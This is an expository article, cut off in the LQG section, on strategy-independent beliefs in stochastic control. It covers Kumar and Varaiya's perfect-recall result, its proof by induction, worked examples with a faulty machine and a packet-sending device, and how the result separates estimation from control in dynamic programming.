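# Strategy-independent beliefs in stochastic control: Kumar and Varaiya's result and the separation of estimation from control

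## The control problem and the information each controller has

Stochastic control is the mathematical study of how to steer a system that is partly subject to chance, usually without observing its true state. A controller estimates the state from noisy measurements and then acts, which changes the system and therefore later measurements. If the controller remembers all its measurements and actions, it can compute the probabilities of the possible hidden states from that record alone, and the result does not depend on the rule it used to choose those actions. This property of the estimate is called strategy independence.

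The usual reference for this result is Kumar and Varaiya's textbook *Stochastic systems* (1986). Its theorem concerns a single controller with perfect recall, meaning one that remembers everything it has observed and done. Later authors gave a version for several controllers, in which the estimate is based on the information they all have in common, but this version holds only in a qualified sense or under special conditions.

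### The model

Time runs in steps $t = 1, \dots, T$. The state $X_t$ contains everything about the system's present condition that bears on its future, such as the position and speed of a vehicle or the length of a queue. It evolves according to

$$X_{t+1} = f_t(X_t, U_t, W_t),$$

where $U_t$ is the controller's action and $W_t$ a random disturbance. The controller does not see $X_t$. It sees

$$Y_t = h_t(X_t, V_t),$$

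where $V_t$ is measurement noise. Each step costs $c_t(X_t, U_t)$, and the aim is to make the expected total cost as small as possible. The controller knows the functions $f_t$, $h_t$ and $c_t$ and the probability distributions of the noises; what it lacks is the values that chance has actually drawn.

The initial state, the disturbances and the measurement noises are mutually independent. Aditya Mahajan's course notes, in the chapter *Introduction*, call this assumption critical. If today's disturbance gave information about tomorrow's, the present state and action would no longer be enough to predict the next state. This model is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. When the controller sees the state directly, so that $Y_t = X_t$, it becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

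### Actions, control laws and strategies

At time $t$ the controller has the record $I_t = (Y_{1:t}, U_{1:t-1})$, where the subscript $1{:}t$ means all values from time 1 to time $t$. The action $U_t$ is the controller's choice at time $t$. A control law $g_t$ is a function that assigns an action $U_t = g_t(I_t)$ to every record the controller might hold at time $t$. A strategy $g = (g_1, \dots, g_T)$ is the collection of laws for all times, also called a "policy" or "design".

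Mahajan and Mannan (2014), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, work through an example that makes the difference concrete. A device stores at most one data packet and sends it over a channel that is either idle or busy. From one step to the next the channel stays as it was with probability 0.75 and switches with probability 0.25. An attempt to send costs 0.4 and a successful one earns 1. An attempt on a busy channel fails, and the packet stays where it is. The device finds out the channel's condition only by trying to send. (The observation here depends on the previous action as well as on the state. Adding the previous action and the previous channel condition to $X_t$ restores the form above.)

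If a packet arrives at each step with probability 0.3 and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the best strategy is to send whenever there is a packet, unless the last attempt was one or two steps ago and found the channel busy. This reactive strategy can be compared with a timetable, which sends at times 1, 4, 7 and so on if there is a packet, regardless of whether the channel was busy before.

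Suppose the device sends at time 1, finds the channel busy, and stays silent at times 2 and 3. Both strategies produce exactly these actions. They would have acted differently if the channel had been idle at time 1, because the reactive strategy sends the next packet as soon as it arrives and the timetable waits until time 4. This difference has no bearing on the channel's current state. If the channel is busy with probability $p$ at one step, it is busy at the next with probability $0.75p + 0.25(1-p)$. Since the channel was known to be busy at time 1, the probability that it is busy is 0.75 at time 2, 0.625 at time 3 and 0.5625 at time 4 under either strategy.

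The probability does depend on the actions themselves. If the device had tried again at time 3 and found the channel busy, the probability at time 4 would be 0.75. The best action also depends on the probability. An attempt at time 3 would succeed with probability 0.375, too low to justify its cost of 0.4, but an attempt at time 4 would succeed with probability 0.4375, which is high enough.

### Belief and information state

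The belief is the conditional probability distribution of what the controller does not know, given what it does:

$$\pi_t(x) = \mathbb{P}^g(X_t = x \mid I_t = i_t).$$

The belief carries the superscript $g$ because the strategy affects the probabilities of events, including the probability that the record $i_t$ occurs. Strategy independence means that the superscript can be dropped, because any two strategies $g$ and $g'$ under which $i_t$ can occur give the same belief after it. The record must be possible under both strategies because a conditional probability is undefined when the event conditioned on has probability zero. For example, a device that never sends cannot have a record that includes an attempt at time 1.

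The state itself still depends on the strategy. Before anyone looks at the record, the chance that the device's buffer is empty at time 4 depends heavily on how the device decides when to send. This dependence disappears only when we condition on the full record, because the strategy's contribution to the probabilities then cancels.

The record is full because the controller has perfect recall, meaning that $I_t \subseteq I_{t+1}$. All the information it has at one time is still available at the next. A device that had not stored whether it tried to send at time 1 would need its own control law to work out what it had probably done.

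The belief also has a practical advantage. It is always a distribution over the same set of states, provided that set does not change with time, whereas the record grows at every step. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011) point out in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* that the number of possible strategies then grows doubly exponentially. With two possible observations and two possible actions, the record at time 3 consists of three observations and two actions and can take 32 values. A control law picks an action for each value, so there are $2^{32}$ possible laws, over four billion, for that step alone.

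A summary that can replace the record in this way is called an information state. Mahajan and Mannan define it as a quantity $Z_t$, computed from $I_t$, that meets one condition. Once $Z_t$ and the current action are known, the rest of the record does not improve the prediction of the current reward or of $Z_{t+1}$. A controller can therefore do as well by choosing its action from $Z_t$ alone as by using the whole record. The belief is an information state. The whole record is trivially one too, as is the state itself when the controller can observe it. For the device, the buffer's content, the last observed channel condition and the age of that observation together form an information state.

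Nayyar and colleagues use "information state" to mean the belief, as does Malikopoulos (2022) in *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*. Kumar and Varaiya's definition, as Mahajan's *Introduction* reports it, requires only a compression of the past whose next value follows from its present value, the new observation and the action. This requirement is so weak that even a constant meets it, though a constant is no use for control. The later arguments rely on the definition that includes prediction.

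### Several controllers

With $n$ controllers, superscripts identify the controller, so controller $i$ observes $Y_t^i$, has information $I_t^i$ and takes action $U_t^i$ by its own law $g_t^i$. The state now depends on all the actions, and the strategy $g$ consists of all the controllers' laws. The information structure specifies what each controller knows at each time. The controllers are in effect a single controller when this structure is classical, which in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) means that every controller receives the same information and has perfect recall.

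Controllers that share a single cost form a team, while controllers that each have their own cost play a game. Members of a team can agree on their strategies beforehand, so each knows the laws the others follow, but not the data they apply them to. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) calls such agents non-strategic. A player in a game may secretly deviate from the strategy the others expect, and may gain by misleading them.

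Controller $i$'s information at time $t$ has two parts, $I_t^i = (C_t, P_t^i)$. The common information $C_t$ is what every controller knows, and the private information $P_t^i$ is whatever else controller $i$ knows. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) models the common information as a shared memory. The controllers add data to it after each step, and nothing is ever deleted. In its private memory, a controller may keep only some of its past observations and actions. The model therefore assumes perfect recall of the common information without assuming that each controller has perfect recall.

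Mahajan and Mannan's example extends to two devices on one channel. Each device sees only its own buffer, so the buffer contents are private information. One step later, each learns whether the other tried to send, and if either did, both also learn the channel's condition. These past actions and channel reports are common information.

What an outsider with access to the common information alone could infer is the common-information belief, the joint distribution of the state and of all the private information:

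$$\Pi_t(x, p^1, \dots, p^n) = \mathbb{P}^g(X_t = x,\, P_t^1 = p^1, \dots, P_t^n = p^n \mid C_t).$$

Here the superscript is harder to drop, because what can be inferred from a device's silence depends on its law. If device 2 sends whenever it has a packet, its silence means that its buffer is empty, but the silence carries no information if its law keeps it silent at that step regardless. This passing of private information through actions or their effects is called signalling.

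### The book and its predecessors

P. R. Kumar and Pravin Varaiya published *Stochastic Systems: Estimation, Identification, and Adaptive Control* with Prentice Hall. Identification means inferring a model of a system from data, and adaptive control means controlling a system while still learning its unknown parameters. The publisher describes the book as a rigorous treatment of the foundations of stochastic control that unifies filtering, estimation and prediction. The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) has since reissued it as number 75 of its Classics in Applied Mathematics. The library record for that edition (Kumar and Varaiya, 2016) lists Kumar at Texas A&M University and Varaiya at the University of California, Berkeley.

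With the past fixed, future beliefs depend on the current action but not on the control law that selected it. Malikopoulos's 2022 chapter cites page 81 of the 1986 edition for this consequence, the most important one for control. Tavafoghi and colleagues call the underlying result the "policy-independence" property of belief and also state it for a single agent with perfect recall.

The idea was about twenty years old when the textbook appeared. In 1965 Charlotte Striebel published a paper on sufficient statistics in the optimal control of stochastic systems. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything relevant to the decision. Murray Wonham's 1968 paper on the separation theorem dealt with linear systems in continuous time, where even showing that the controls do not alter the information in the observations requires care. Wonham ensured this by allowing only control laws whose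 output varies in a sufficiently regular way with the observations, and then extended the theorem beyond quadratic costs.

Hans Witsenhausen's 1971 paper on separation for discrete-time systems also set out a general model of control by several stations with different information. According to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025), researchers still use that model for communication networks, queues and networked control. Mahajan's notes cite a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen for the general question of when a conditional expectation is independent of the policy. So Kumar and Varaiya's book is better seen as the standard reference for the one-controller result than as its origin.

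Most work on common information dates from after 2010. Nayyar and colleagues wrote in 2011 that no analogous separation was known for general decentralised systems. Nayyar, Gupta, Langbort and Başar, in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012), then used the one-controller result to show that the common-information belief is strategy-independent in certain special games. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) uses this property to prove that a common-information belief is the same under two different strategies. Strategy independence has to be proved for each such information structure, because the textbook theorem covers only the controller that holds the whole record.

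## Why one controller's belief does not depend on its strategy

The theorem for a single controller with perfect recall compares two strategies after the same record. Take any strategies $g$ and $g'$, and any record $i_t = (y_{1:t}, u_{1:t-1})$ that has positive probability under both. Then for every state $x$,

$$\mathbb{P}^{g}(X_t = x \mid y_{1:t}, u_{1:t-1}) = \mathbb{P}^{g'}(X_t = x \mid y_{1:t}, u_{1:t-1}).$$

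If both strategies are deterministic, they must prescribe the same actions along this record, since otherwise one of them could not produce it. They may differ arbitrarily after other records, as the packet-sending device's reactive strategy and timetable did.

### A machine with an unreliable sensor

A machine is either faulty ($X_t = 1$) or working ($X_t = 0$), with probability 1/2 each at the start. A sensor reports its condition and is right with probability 0.8. After each reading the controller either continues or repairs. If it continues, the machine stays in the same condition with probability 0.9. If it repairs, the machine is faulty or working at the next step with probability 1/2 each, whatever its condition was before.

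Suppose the sensor reads 1, the controller continues, and the sensor reads 1 again. After the first reading the probability of a fault is 0.8, because the two conditions were equally likely beforehand. One step of continued operation changes it to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. The second reading of 1 had probability 0.8 if the machine is now faulty and 0.2 if it is working, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a fault is

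$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.74}{0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26} = \frac{0.592}{0.644} \approx 0.919.$$

This calculation uses the fact that the controller continued, but not its reason for continuing. One controller might always continue, while another repairs only after a reading of 0. After a reading of 1, both continue and both arrive at the same belief, 0.919.

### The proof

Assume for simplicity that the states, readings and actions come from finite sets. Let $g_t(u \mid i_t)$ be the probability that the control law at time $t$ selects action $u$ after the record $i_t$. For a deterministic law this is 1 for one action and 0 for all others. The proof uses three properties of the model:

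- $\mathbb{P}^g(u_t \mid x_t, i_t) = g_t(u_t \mid i_t)$. The record is the law's only input, so the hidden state can influence the action only through the record.
- $\mathbb{P}^g(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, i_t, u_t) = \mathbb{P}(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$. The disturbance $W_t$ is independent of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mathbb{P}^g(y_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1}, i_t, u_t) = \mathbb{P}(y_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1})$. The same holds for the measurement noise $V_{t+1}$.

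Malikopoulos states the properties of the state and the measurement as lemmas. *Separation of Learning and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), an earlier paper by Malikopoulos, justifies them for a team of controllers, which includes the single controller as a special case. The current state and the actions determine the distribution of the next state, and that state determines the distribution of the measurement, so the strategy appears in neither distribution.

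The proof goes by induction on time. At $t = 1$ the record is the single reading $y_1$. The controller has not yet acted, so its strategy cannot matter, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_1(x) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(y_1 \mid x)\,\mathbb{P}(X_1 = x)}{\sum_{x'} \mathbb{P}(y_1 \mid x')\,\mathbb{P}(X_1 = x')}.$$

Now suppose that the belief $\pi_t$ after $i_t$ is the same under every strategy that can produce $i_t$. The controller takes action $u_t$ and receives the reading $y_{t+1}$. By the three properties, the joint probability of the action, the reading and the next state is

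$$\mathbb{P}^g(x_{t+1}, u_t, y_{t+1} \mid i_t) = g_t(u_t \mid i_t)\; \mathbb{P}(y_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1}) \sum_{x_t} \mathbb{P}(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\, \pi_t(x_t).$$

The factor $g_t(u_t \mid i_t)$ stands outside the sum because it does not involve the state. To obtain the new belief, we divide by the total of this expression over all values of $x_{t+1}$. The same factor multiplies every term of that total, so it cancels:

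$$\pi_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(y_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1}) \sum_{x_t} \mathbb{P}(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\, \pi_t(x_t)}{\sum_{x'} \mathbb{P}(y_{t+1} \mid x') \sum_{x_t} \mathbb{P}(x' \mid x_t, u_t)\, \pi_t(x_t)}.$$

The right-hand side contains only the old belief, the action, the reading and the known probabilities of the model. The old belief is the same for both strategies by assumption, so the new one is too, and the theorem follows for all $t$.

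The induction also yields a rule for updating the belief, $\pi_{t+1} = F(\pi_t, u_t, y_{t+1})$, known as the filter. The lecture notes *Problems with Partial Information* divide it into the two steps used in the machine example. Propagation carries the old belief through the dynamics (from 0.8 to 0.74), and the update applies Bayes' rule to the new reading (from 0.74 to 0.919). In these notes, the strategy drops out at the propagation step, where $\mathbb{P}(X_t \mid i_t, u_t) = \mathbb{P}(X_t \mid i_t)$. The action is a function of the record, so anyone who has the record learns nothing more about the state from seeing the action.

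Applying the same argument from the first step to the last gives the probability of a whole path of states together with the record:

$$\mathbb{P}^g(x_{1:t}, i_t) = \Big[\prod_{s=1}^{t-1} g_s(u_s \mid i_s)\Big]\, \mathbb{P}(x_1) \prod_{s=1}^{t} \mathbb{P}(y_s \mid x_s) \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} \mathbb{P}(x_{s+1} \mid x_s, u_s).$$

The bracket contains all the terms that depend on the strategy. Changing the strategy multiplies the probability of every path by the same number, so the paths' relative probabilities stay the same. Beliefs about past states are therefore also strategy-independent. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* uses this more general result when it treats the current state and the previous $d$ states as one enlarged state.

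When measurements are continuous, every individual record has probability zero, so densities replace probabilities. Malikopoulos states the theorem in this form. The belief is then a density function, which in general a finite list of numbers cannot describe. A Gaussian belief is an important exception, because its mean and covariance describe it fully.

### Randomised strategies

The proof does not require $g_t(u \mid i_t)$ to be 0 or 1, so it also covers a controller that chooses its actions at random. Suppose there are 10,000 of the machines above. If their controllers always continue, about 3,220 machines will produce the record "1, continue, 1", and about 2,960 of those will be faulty. If the controllers instead continue only a quarter of the time after a reading of 1, about 805 machines will produce that record, and about 740 of those will be faulty. The faulty share is 0.919 in both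 cases.

A controller may also randomise by drawing a complete deterministic strategy at the start and following it throughout. The probability of a record then includes an average over the strategies it could have drawn, but this average is still the same factor for every path of states. Sinha and Mahajan point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) that, with perfect recall, the two ways of randomising perform equally well by Kuhn's theorem from game theory. Neither can do better than the best deterministic strategy.

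The argument relies on the coin being independent of the machine. Suppose instead that an operator standing beside the machine can hear whether it is faulty, and continues only if it is working. Someone who sees only the record "1, continue, 1" and knows the operator's habit can infer that the machine was working at time 1, despite the first reading. The probability of a fault at time 2 is then 0.1 before the second reading and $0.08/0.26 \approx 0.308$ after it, far below 0.919. In the proof, the operator's law would be $g_t(u_t \mid i_t, x_t)$. This factor depends on the state, so it has to stay inside the sum and no longer cancels. The theorem therefore requires that the record include every action and that whoever chose the actions knew nothing relevant beyond the record.

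### Leaving something out of the record

If the controller keeps its two readings but not its action, its belief depends on its strategy. Given only the readings (1, 1), a controller that always continues should assign a fault probability 0.919. One that always repairs should assign it 0.8, because the repair made the first reading uninformative about the machine's present condition.

Neither controller has made a mistake. If a controller's law is deterministic and it still has all its readings, it can use the law to reconstruct the missing actions, but a controller with a different law will reconstruct them differently. If the controller chose between continuing and repairing by tossing a fair coin, it cannot recover the action and has to average over the two possibilities, which gives $0.496/0.572 \approx 0.867$.

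Forgetting a reading has a similar effect, even if the controller remembers every action. Suppose it knows that it continued at time 1 and that the sensor reads 1 at time 2, but has forgotten the first reading. If its strategy is always to continue, it can infer nothing about the first reading from having continued, and the belief is 0.8. If it repairs only after a 0, it must have read a 1, and the belief is 0.919. If it repairs only after a 1, it must have read a 0, and the belief is 0.584. The table gives the probability of a fault at time 2 for four strategies.

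| What the controller remembers | Always continue | Repair only after 0 | Repair only after 1 | Always repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, continue, 1 | 0.919 | 0.919 | cannot occur | cannot occur |
| Readings 1 and 1, action forgotten | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Continue, then 1, first reading forgotten | 0.8 | 0.919 | 0.584 | cannot occur |

All the strategies that can produce the information agree only in the top row. Perfect recall is thus a real requirement that many practical controllers do not meet. Some agents keep only a fixed number of recent observations and actions, which reinforcement learning researchers call frame stacking. Sinha and Mahajan give this as a simple example of a memory that need not be an information state.

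*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) analyses a problem with a greater loss of memory. A different controller acts at each stage. The first sees the initial state exactly, and each later one sees only a noisy measurement of the current state, not the earlier controllers' observations. Each action except the last therefore both regulates the state and affects the signal that the next controller receives.

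The last controller cannot interpret its reading without knowing the earlier controllers' laws. Suppose the state is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s$, and the measurement noise has variance 1. The best estimate of the state is then the reading multiplied by $s/(s+1)$, so a reading of 3 leads to an estimate of 2.4 if $s = 4$, but only 1.5 if $s = 1$. The earlier laws determine $s$, because a law that pushes the state harder towards zero leaves it less spread out. If the last controller had the complete record of earlier observations and actions, it would not need to know those laws.

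### Noise, models and impossible records

The proof used the independence of the noises, which Mahajan's notes call critical. This assumption matters for the filter, but strategy independence holds without it. If the actions are fixed at their recorded values, only the initial state and the noises determine whether the readings match the record, and this is true for any joint distribution of the initial state and noises. For a given strategy, the record alone determines whether the strategy selects those actions after those readings. The strategy therefore still contributes a factor that is the same for every state, and this factor cancels as before.

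The step-by-step update can fail when the sensor's errors are not independent over time. Suppose the machine's sensor is either always right, with probability 0.8, or always wrong, with probability 0.2. After a first reading of 1, the belief in a fault is 0.8, as before. After "1, continue, 1", either the sensor is right and the machine was faulty both times, or the sensor is wrong and the machine was working both times. These explanations have probabilities 0.36 and 0.09, so the belief is again 0.8. Every strategy that can produce the record gives this value, but the filter, applied to the old belief of 0.8, would wrongly give 0.919. It treats the errors in the two readings as independent, although this sensor is either right both times or wrong both times.

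The remedy is to include the sensor's character in the state. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, notes that enlarging the state this way typically brings a model into the required form. The filter also does not need full independence. Sinha and Mahajan assume only that the next state and the next observation, taken together, depend on the past through the current state and action alone. This allows the action to affect the observation directly, as with the device that learns the channel's condition only by trying to send.

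The belief still depends on the model, so strategy independence does not guarantee that it is correct. The filter uses the transition probabilities and the sensor's accuracy, and if these are wrong, the belief will be wrong too, though equally wrong under every strategy. If the sensor is actually right only 60% of the time, the correct belief after "1, continue, 1" is about 0.674, but a controller that assumes 80% will compute 0.919.

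A controller that is unsure of the model can still use the theorem if it has a prior distribution over the possibilities, because it can treat the unknown quantity as a part of the state that never changes. Suppose it considers accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 equally likely. After "1, continue, 1" it should assign a probability of 0.81 to a fault and raise its probability for the higher accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.56. Both numbers are the same under every strategy that continues after a reading of 1. Without a model or a prior over models, the controller cannot apply Bayes' rule. Sinha and Mahajan therefore regard dependence on a model as one of the two main limitations of belief-based control, along with the computing effort. This dependence rules out the method for model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act without a model of its surroundings.

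The last premise is that both strategies can produce the record. Under "always repair", the record "1, continue, 1" cannot occur, so the theorem does not apply. The filter still returns 0.919, which is a sensible value to adopt because it is the correct belief for any strategy that can produce the record. The record's probability can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is positive. A controller that repairs 99 times out of 100 after a reading of 1 will rarely see the record, but when it does, its belief is 0.919.

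Some records are impossible under every strategy. If the sensor never erred and the machine never changed while running, a reading of 1, then "continue", then a reading of 0 could not occur. The filter's denominator would be zero for that record, and if the record appeared in practice, the model would have to be false.

### What the strategy still changes

The theorem fixes the belief for each record, but the strategy affects which records occur and how often. If the controller always continues, its belief in a fault at time 2 will be 0.919 or 0.081 with probability 0.322 each, and 0.584 or 0.416 with probability 0.178 each. If it always repairs, its belief will be 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability.

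The machine's actual condition depends on the strategy too. The chance that it is faulty at time 2, before anyone looks at a reading, is 0.62 if the controller repairs only after a 0 and 0.38 if it repairs only after a 1. The second strategy is plainly more sensible, and strategy independence does not reduce the difference between these probabilities.

A strategy can also determine how much the controller learns. *Problems with Partial Information* describes this as a dual role of control, in which an action changes the state and also influences the next observation, always through the state and sometimes directly. Kreidl studies cases where the action is taken for its direct influence on the observation, as when a physician orders a test before deciding on a treatment.

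To illustrate this, suppose the machine has a third action, "test", which has the same effect on the machine as continuing but makes the next reading right with probability 0.95. After a first reading of 1, a test followed by another 1 raises the belief in a fault to 0.982, and a test followed by a 0 lowers it to 0.130. If the controller continues instead, the two beliefs are 0.919 and 0.416. All four values are strategy-independent, since each belongs to a complete record. But a controller whose strategy never calls for a test will never hold the sharper beliefs. Whether they justify the test depends on costs, which the filter does not take into account.

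## How strategy independence separates estimation from control

The machine's controller has to weigh costs as well as probabilities when choosing between continuing and repairing. Suppose that a fault at the next step costs 1 and a repair costs 0.2. If the controller continues when its belief in a fault is $b$, the machine will be faulty at the next step with probability $0.9b + 0.1(1-b)$, so the expected cost is $0.1 + 0.8b$. If it repairs, the expected cost is $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$, whatever $b$ is. Repair is therefore better when $b$ exceeds 0.75.

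After the first reading, $b$ is 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. At 0.8 the controller should repair, at a cost of 0.7 instead of 0.74 for continuing. At 0.2 it should continue, at a cost of 0.26. The optimal expected cost is the average, 0.48. Without a sensor, the belief would be 0.5 and the controller should continue, at an expected cost of 0.5 instead of 0.7 for repairing, so the reading lowers the expected cost by 0.02.

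The controller needs only $b$ to make the last decision. Earlier actions also affect later beliefs and choices.

### From the filter to a dynamic program

Dynamic programming solves such a problem backwards, starting from the last decision. Kreidl begins with a program on complete records, in which $J_t(i_t)$ is the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onwards after the record $i_t$:

$$J_t(i_t) = \min_u \mathbb{E}\big[c(X_t, u) + J_{t+1}(i_t, u, Y_{t+1}) \mid i_t, u\big].$$

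This is correct but unwieldy, because it needs a separate minimisation for every possible record. Strategy independence lets the belief replace the record.

Consider the cost of the current step first. Given the record, the action reveals nothing more about the state, so the expected cost is

$$\tilde c(\pi_t, u_t) = \sum_x c(x, u_t)\, \pi_t(x),$$

which depends only on the belief and the action. For the machine, $c$ is 0.9 for continuing when it is faulty, 0.1 for continuing when it is working, and 0.7 for repairing in either condition.

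The belief and the action also determine the probability of each possible next reading, which is the denominator of the filter $F$. The filter then gives the new belief, so the distribution of $\pi_{t+1}$ depends on the past only through $\pi_t$ and $u_t$. Yüksel (2026), in *Optimization and Control of Stochastic Systems*, states as a theorem that beliefs and actions form a controlled Markov process whose transition probabilities are the same under every strategy. The controller cannot observe the state but knows its own belief, so it can treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with the belief as the state.

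The dynamic program is therefore

$$V_t(\pi) = \min_u \mathbb{E}\big[c(X_t, u) + V_{t+1}(F(\pi, u, Y_{t+1}))\big], \qquad V_{T+1} = 0,$$

where the expectation takes $X_t$ to have distribution $\pi$. (The value function $V_t(\pi)$ always carries its argument here, which distinguishes it from the measurement noise $V_t$.)

To see that no strategy can do better, let $J_t^g(i_t)$ be the expected cost from time $t$ onwards under a strategy $g$. Suppose we already know that $J_{t+1}^g(i_{t+1}) \ge V_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1})$ for every strategy and every record it can produce. Then, with $u_t = g_t(i_t)$,

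$$J_t^g(i_t) \;\ge\; \tilde c(\pi_t, u_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(F(\pi_t, u_t, Y_{t+1}))\big] \;\ge\; V_t(\pi_t).$$

The first inequality uses the assumption about time $t+1$, and the second holds because $V_t(\pi_t)$ is the minimum over all actions. Both become equalities if the controller takes the minimising action from time $t$ onwards. A minimising action always exists when there are finitely many actions. For more general action sets, Yüksel requires conditions such as continuity of the costs and transition probabilities.

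The minimising action at time $t$ depends on the past only through $\pi_t$. A controller that takes over the machine from a careless predecessor and has a complete record can act optimally from then on without knowing what rule the predecessor followed.

Suppose the machine's controller now makes two decisions, at times 1 and 2, with the same costs for each. The value function at time 2 is still $V_2(b) = \min(0.1 + 0.8b,\ 0.7)$. If the first reading is 1, then $b = 0.8$, and continuing has an expected immediate cost of 0.74. The next belief will be 0.919 with probability 0.644, and the controller will then repair at a cost of 0.7, or it will be 0.416 with probability 0.356, and the controller will then continue at an expected cost of 0.433. These average 0.605, so the total expected cost of continuing is 1.345. Repairing costs 0.7 immediately and restarts the one-decision problem, which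 has an optimal expected cost of 0.48, for a total of 1.18. If the first reading is 0, continuing has a total expected cost of 0.568, and repairing still has a total of 1.18. The controller therefore repairs after a 1 and continues after a 0, and the optimal expected cost of both decisions, averaged over the first reading, is 0.874.

After a reading of 1, repair is now better by 0.165, compared with 0.04 when there was a single decision. A repair at time 1 also makes a fault at time 3 less likely, so the threshold for repair falls from a belief of 0.75 to about 0.664.

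### What would go wrong if the filter contained the strategy

If the next belief also depended on the control laws $g$, the filter would have the form $F^g(\pi, u, y)$. The expression to minimise would then contain $V_{t+1}(F^g(\pi, u, Y_{t+1}))$, so the best action would depend on $g$. The backward calculation could not proceed, because it has to determine the later decisions before the earlier laws have been chosen.

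This happens to the controller that remembers its action but forgets its first reading. After "continue, then 1", its belief is 0.8 if its law was always to continue, so it should repair. If its law was to repair only after a 1, the same remembered data give a belief of 0.584, and it should continue, at an expected cost of 0.567 instead of 0.7.

This controller also cannot choose its time-1 law separately for each reading, because what it can later infer from having continued after a 0 depends on whether it would also have continued after a 1. It has to choose the whole function from readings to actions at once, as a coordinator does when several controllers hold private information.

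### Three claims that share a name

Control theorists use "separation" for at least three claims. One-way separation is the property already proved, that the belief depends on the actions but not on the strategy behind them. Kreidl points out that the solution of the filtering problem does not depend on the cost function either. If the price of a repair rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the threshold for a single decision rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The controller should then no longer repair after a first reading of 1, although its belief is still 0.8. The separation is one-way because the choice of action depends on the belief.

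*Optimal Control for LQG Systems on Graphs* (2014) states the classical result that, in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem with one controller, any two linear strategies lead to the same conditional mean and covariance. For several controllers on a network, the paper proves only that each controller's estimate is independent of some parts of the strategy.

A second claim is that the controller loses nothing by choosing its actions from its belief alone. Yüksel calls such strategies "separated" because they first compute the belief and then choose the action from it. The dynamic program establishes this claim, but it requires both one-way separation and that the next reading be predictable from the belief and the action.

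The sensor whose accuracy may be 0.8 or 0.6 shows the difference. Suppose the controller tracks only the probability of a fault, which is always 0.5 after a repair. If the record before the repair was "1, continue, 1", the two agreeing readings have made the higher accuracy more likely, and another 1 after the repair raises the fault probability to 0.711. If the record was just "1", the same reading after the repair raises it to 0.700. These beliefs are all strategy-independent, but the fault probability alone does not determine the next belief. The dynamic program works again if the state includes the accuracy.

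Certainty equivalence is a much stronger claim than separation. It means that the controller can treat its best estimate of the state as the truth and use the control law that would be optimal if it could see the state. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil first stated the idea in economics.

A common definition of certainty equivalence replaces every random quantity by its mean, but van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, show that the result can depend on how the system is written. If a coefficient $a$ equals $b^2$, and $b$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability, then replacing $a$ by its mean gives 5, but replacing $b$ by its mean gives $a = 4$. Under their own definition, which avoids this ambiguity, the controller takes at each time the conditional expectation of the action that would be best if it knew all the uncertain quantities, including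 future disturbances.

This expectation makes no sense for the machine, because there is no action halfway between continuing and repairing. The nearest equivalent is to act as if the more probable condition were certain, which means repairing whenever the belief exceeds 0.5. After "0, continue, 1" the belief is 0.584, so this rule would repair at a cost of 0.7, even though continuing costs only 0.567. The controller still needs only the belief, but it has to use the probability itself rather than rounding it to 0 or 1.

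Authors define the separation principle differently. Kreidl uses the term for control based on the whole belief, while Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, require the optimal action to depend only on the conditional mean. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) defines it as combining the best state estimate with the control law for a known state, which is certainty equivalence. The suboptimality it reports therefore does not apply to control based on the whole belief.

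### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem

All three claims hold in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. The state and the readings follow

$$X_{t+1} = A X_t + B U_t + W_t, \qquad Y_t = C X_t + V_t,$$

the initial state and the noises are Gaussian, and each step costs $X_t^\top Q X_t + U_t^\top R U_t$. The belief is then Gaussian, with mean $m_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. The filter for this case is the Kalman filter.

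A controller that uses $m_t$ in place of $X_t$ needs a justification, because minimising the estimation error and minimising the control cost are different optimisation problems, and an estimate that solves the first need not solve the second (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). The behaviour of the error $e_t = X_t - m_t$ provides this justification.

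Because the system is linear, the state is the sum of what it would have been without control and the accumulated effect of past actions. The controller knows those actions and can subtract their effect from the state and the readings. Yüksel shows that this leaves the problem of estimating an uncontrolled system, which has exactly the same estimation error as the controlled one. The error depends on the initial state and the noises, whatever the controller does.

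Given the record, the error has mean zero, so the expected cost of the state splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_t^\top Q X_t] = \mathbb{E}[m_t^\top Q m_t] + \mathbb{E}[e_t^\top Q e_t].$$

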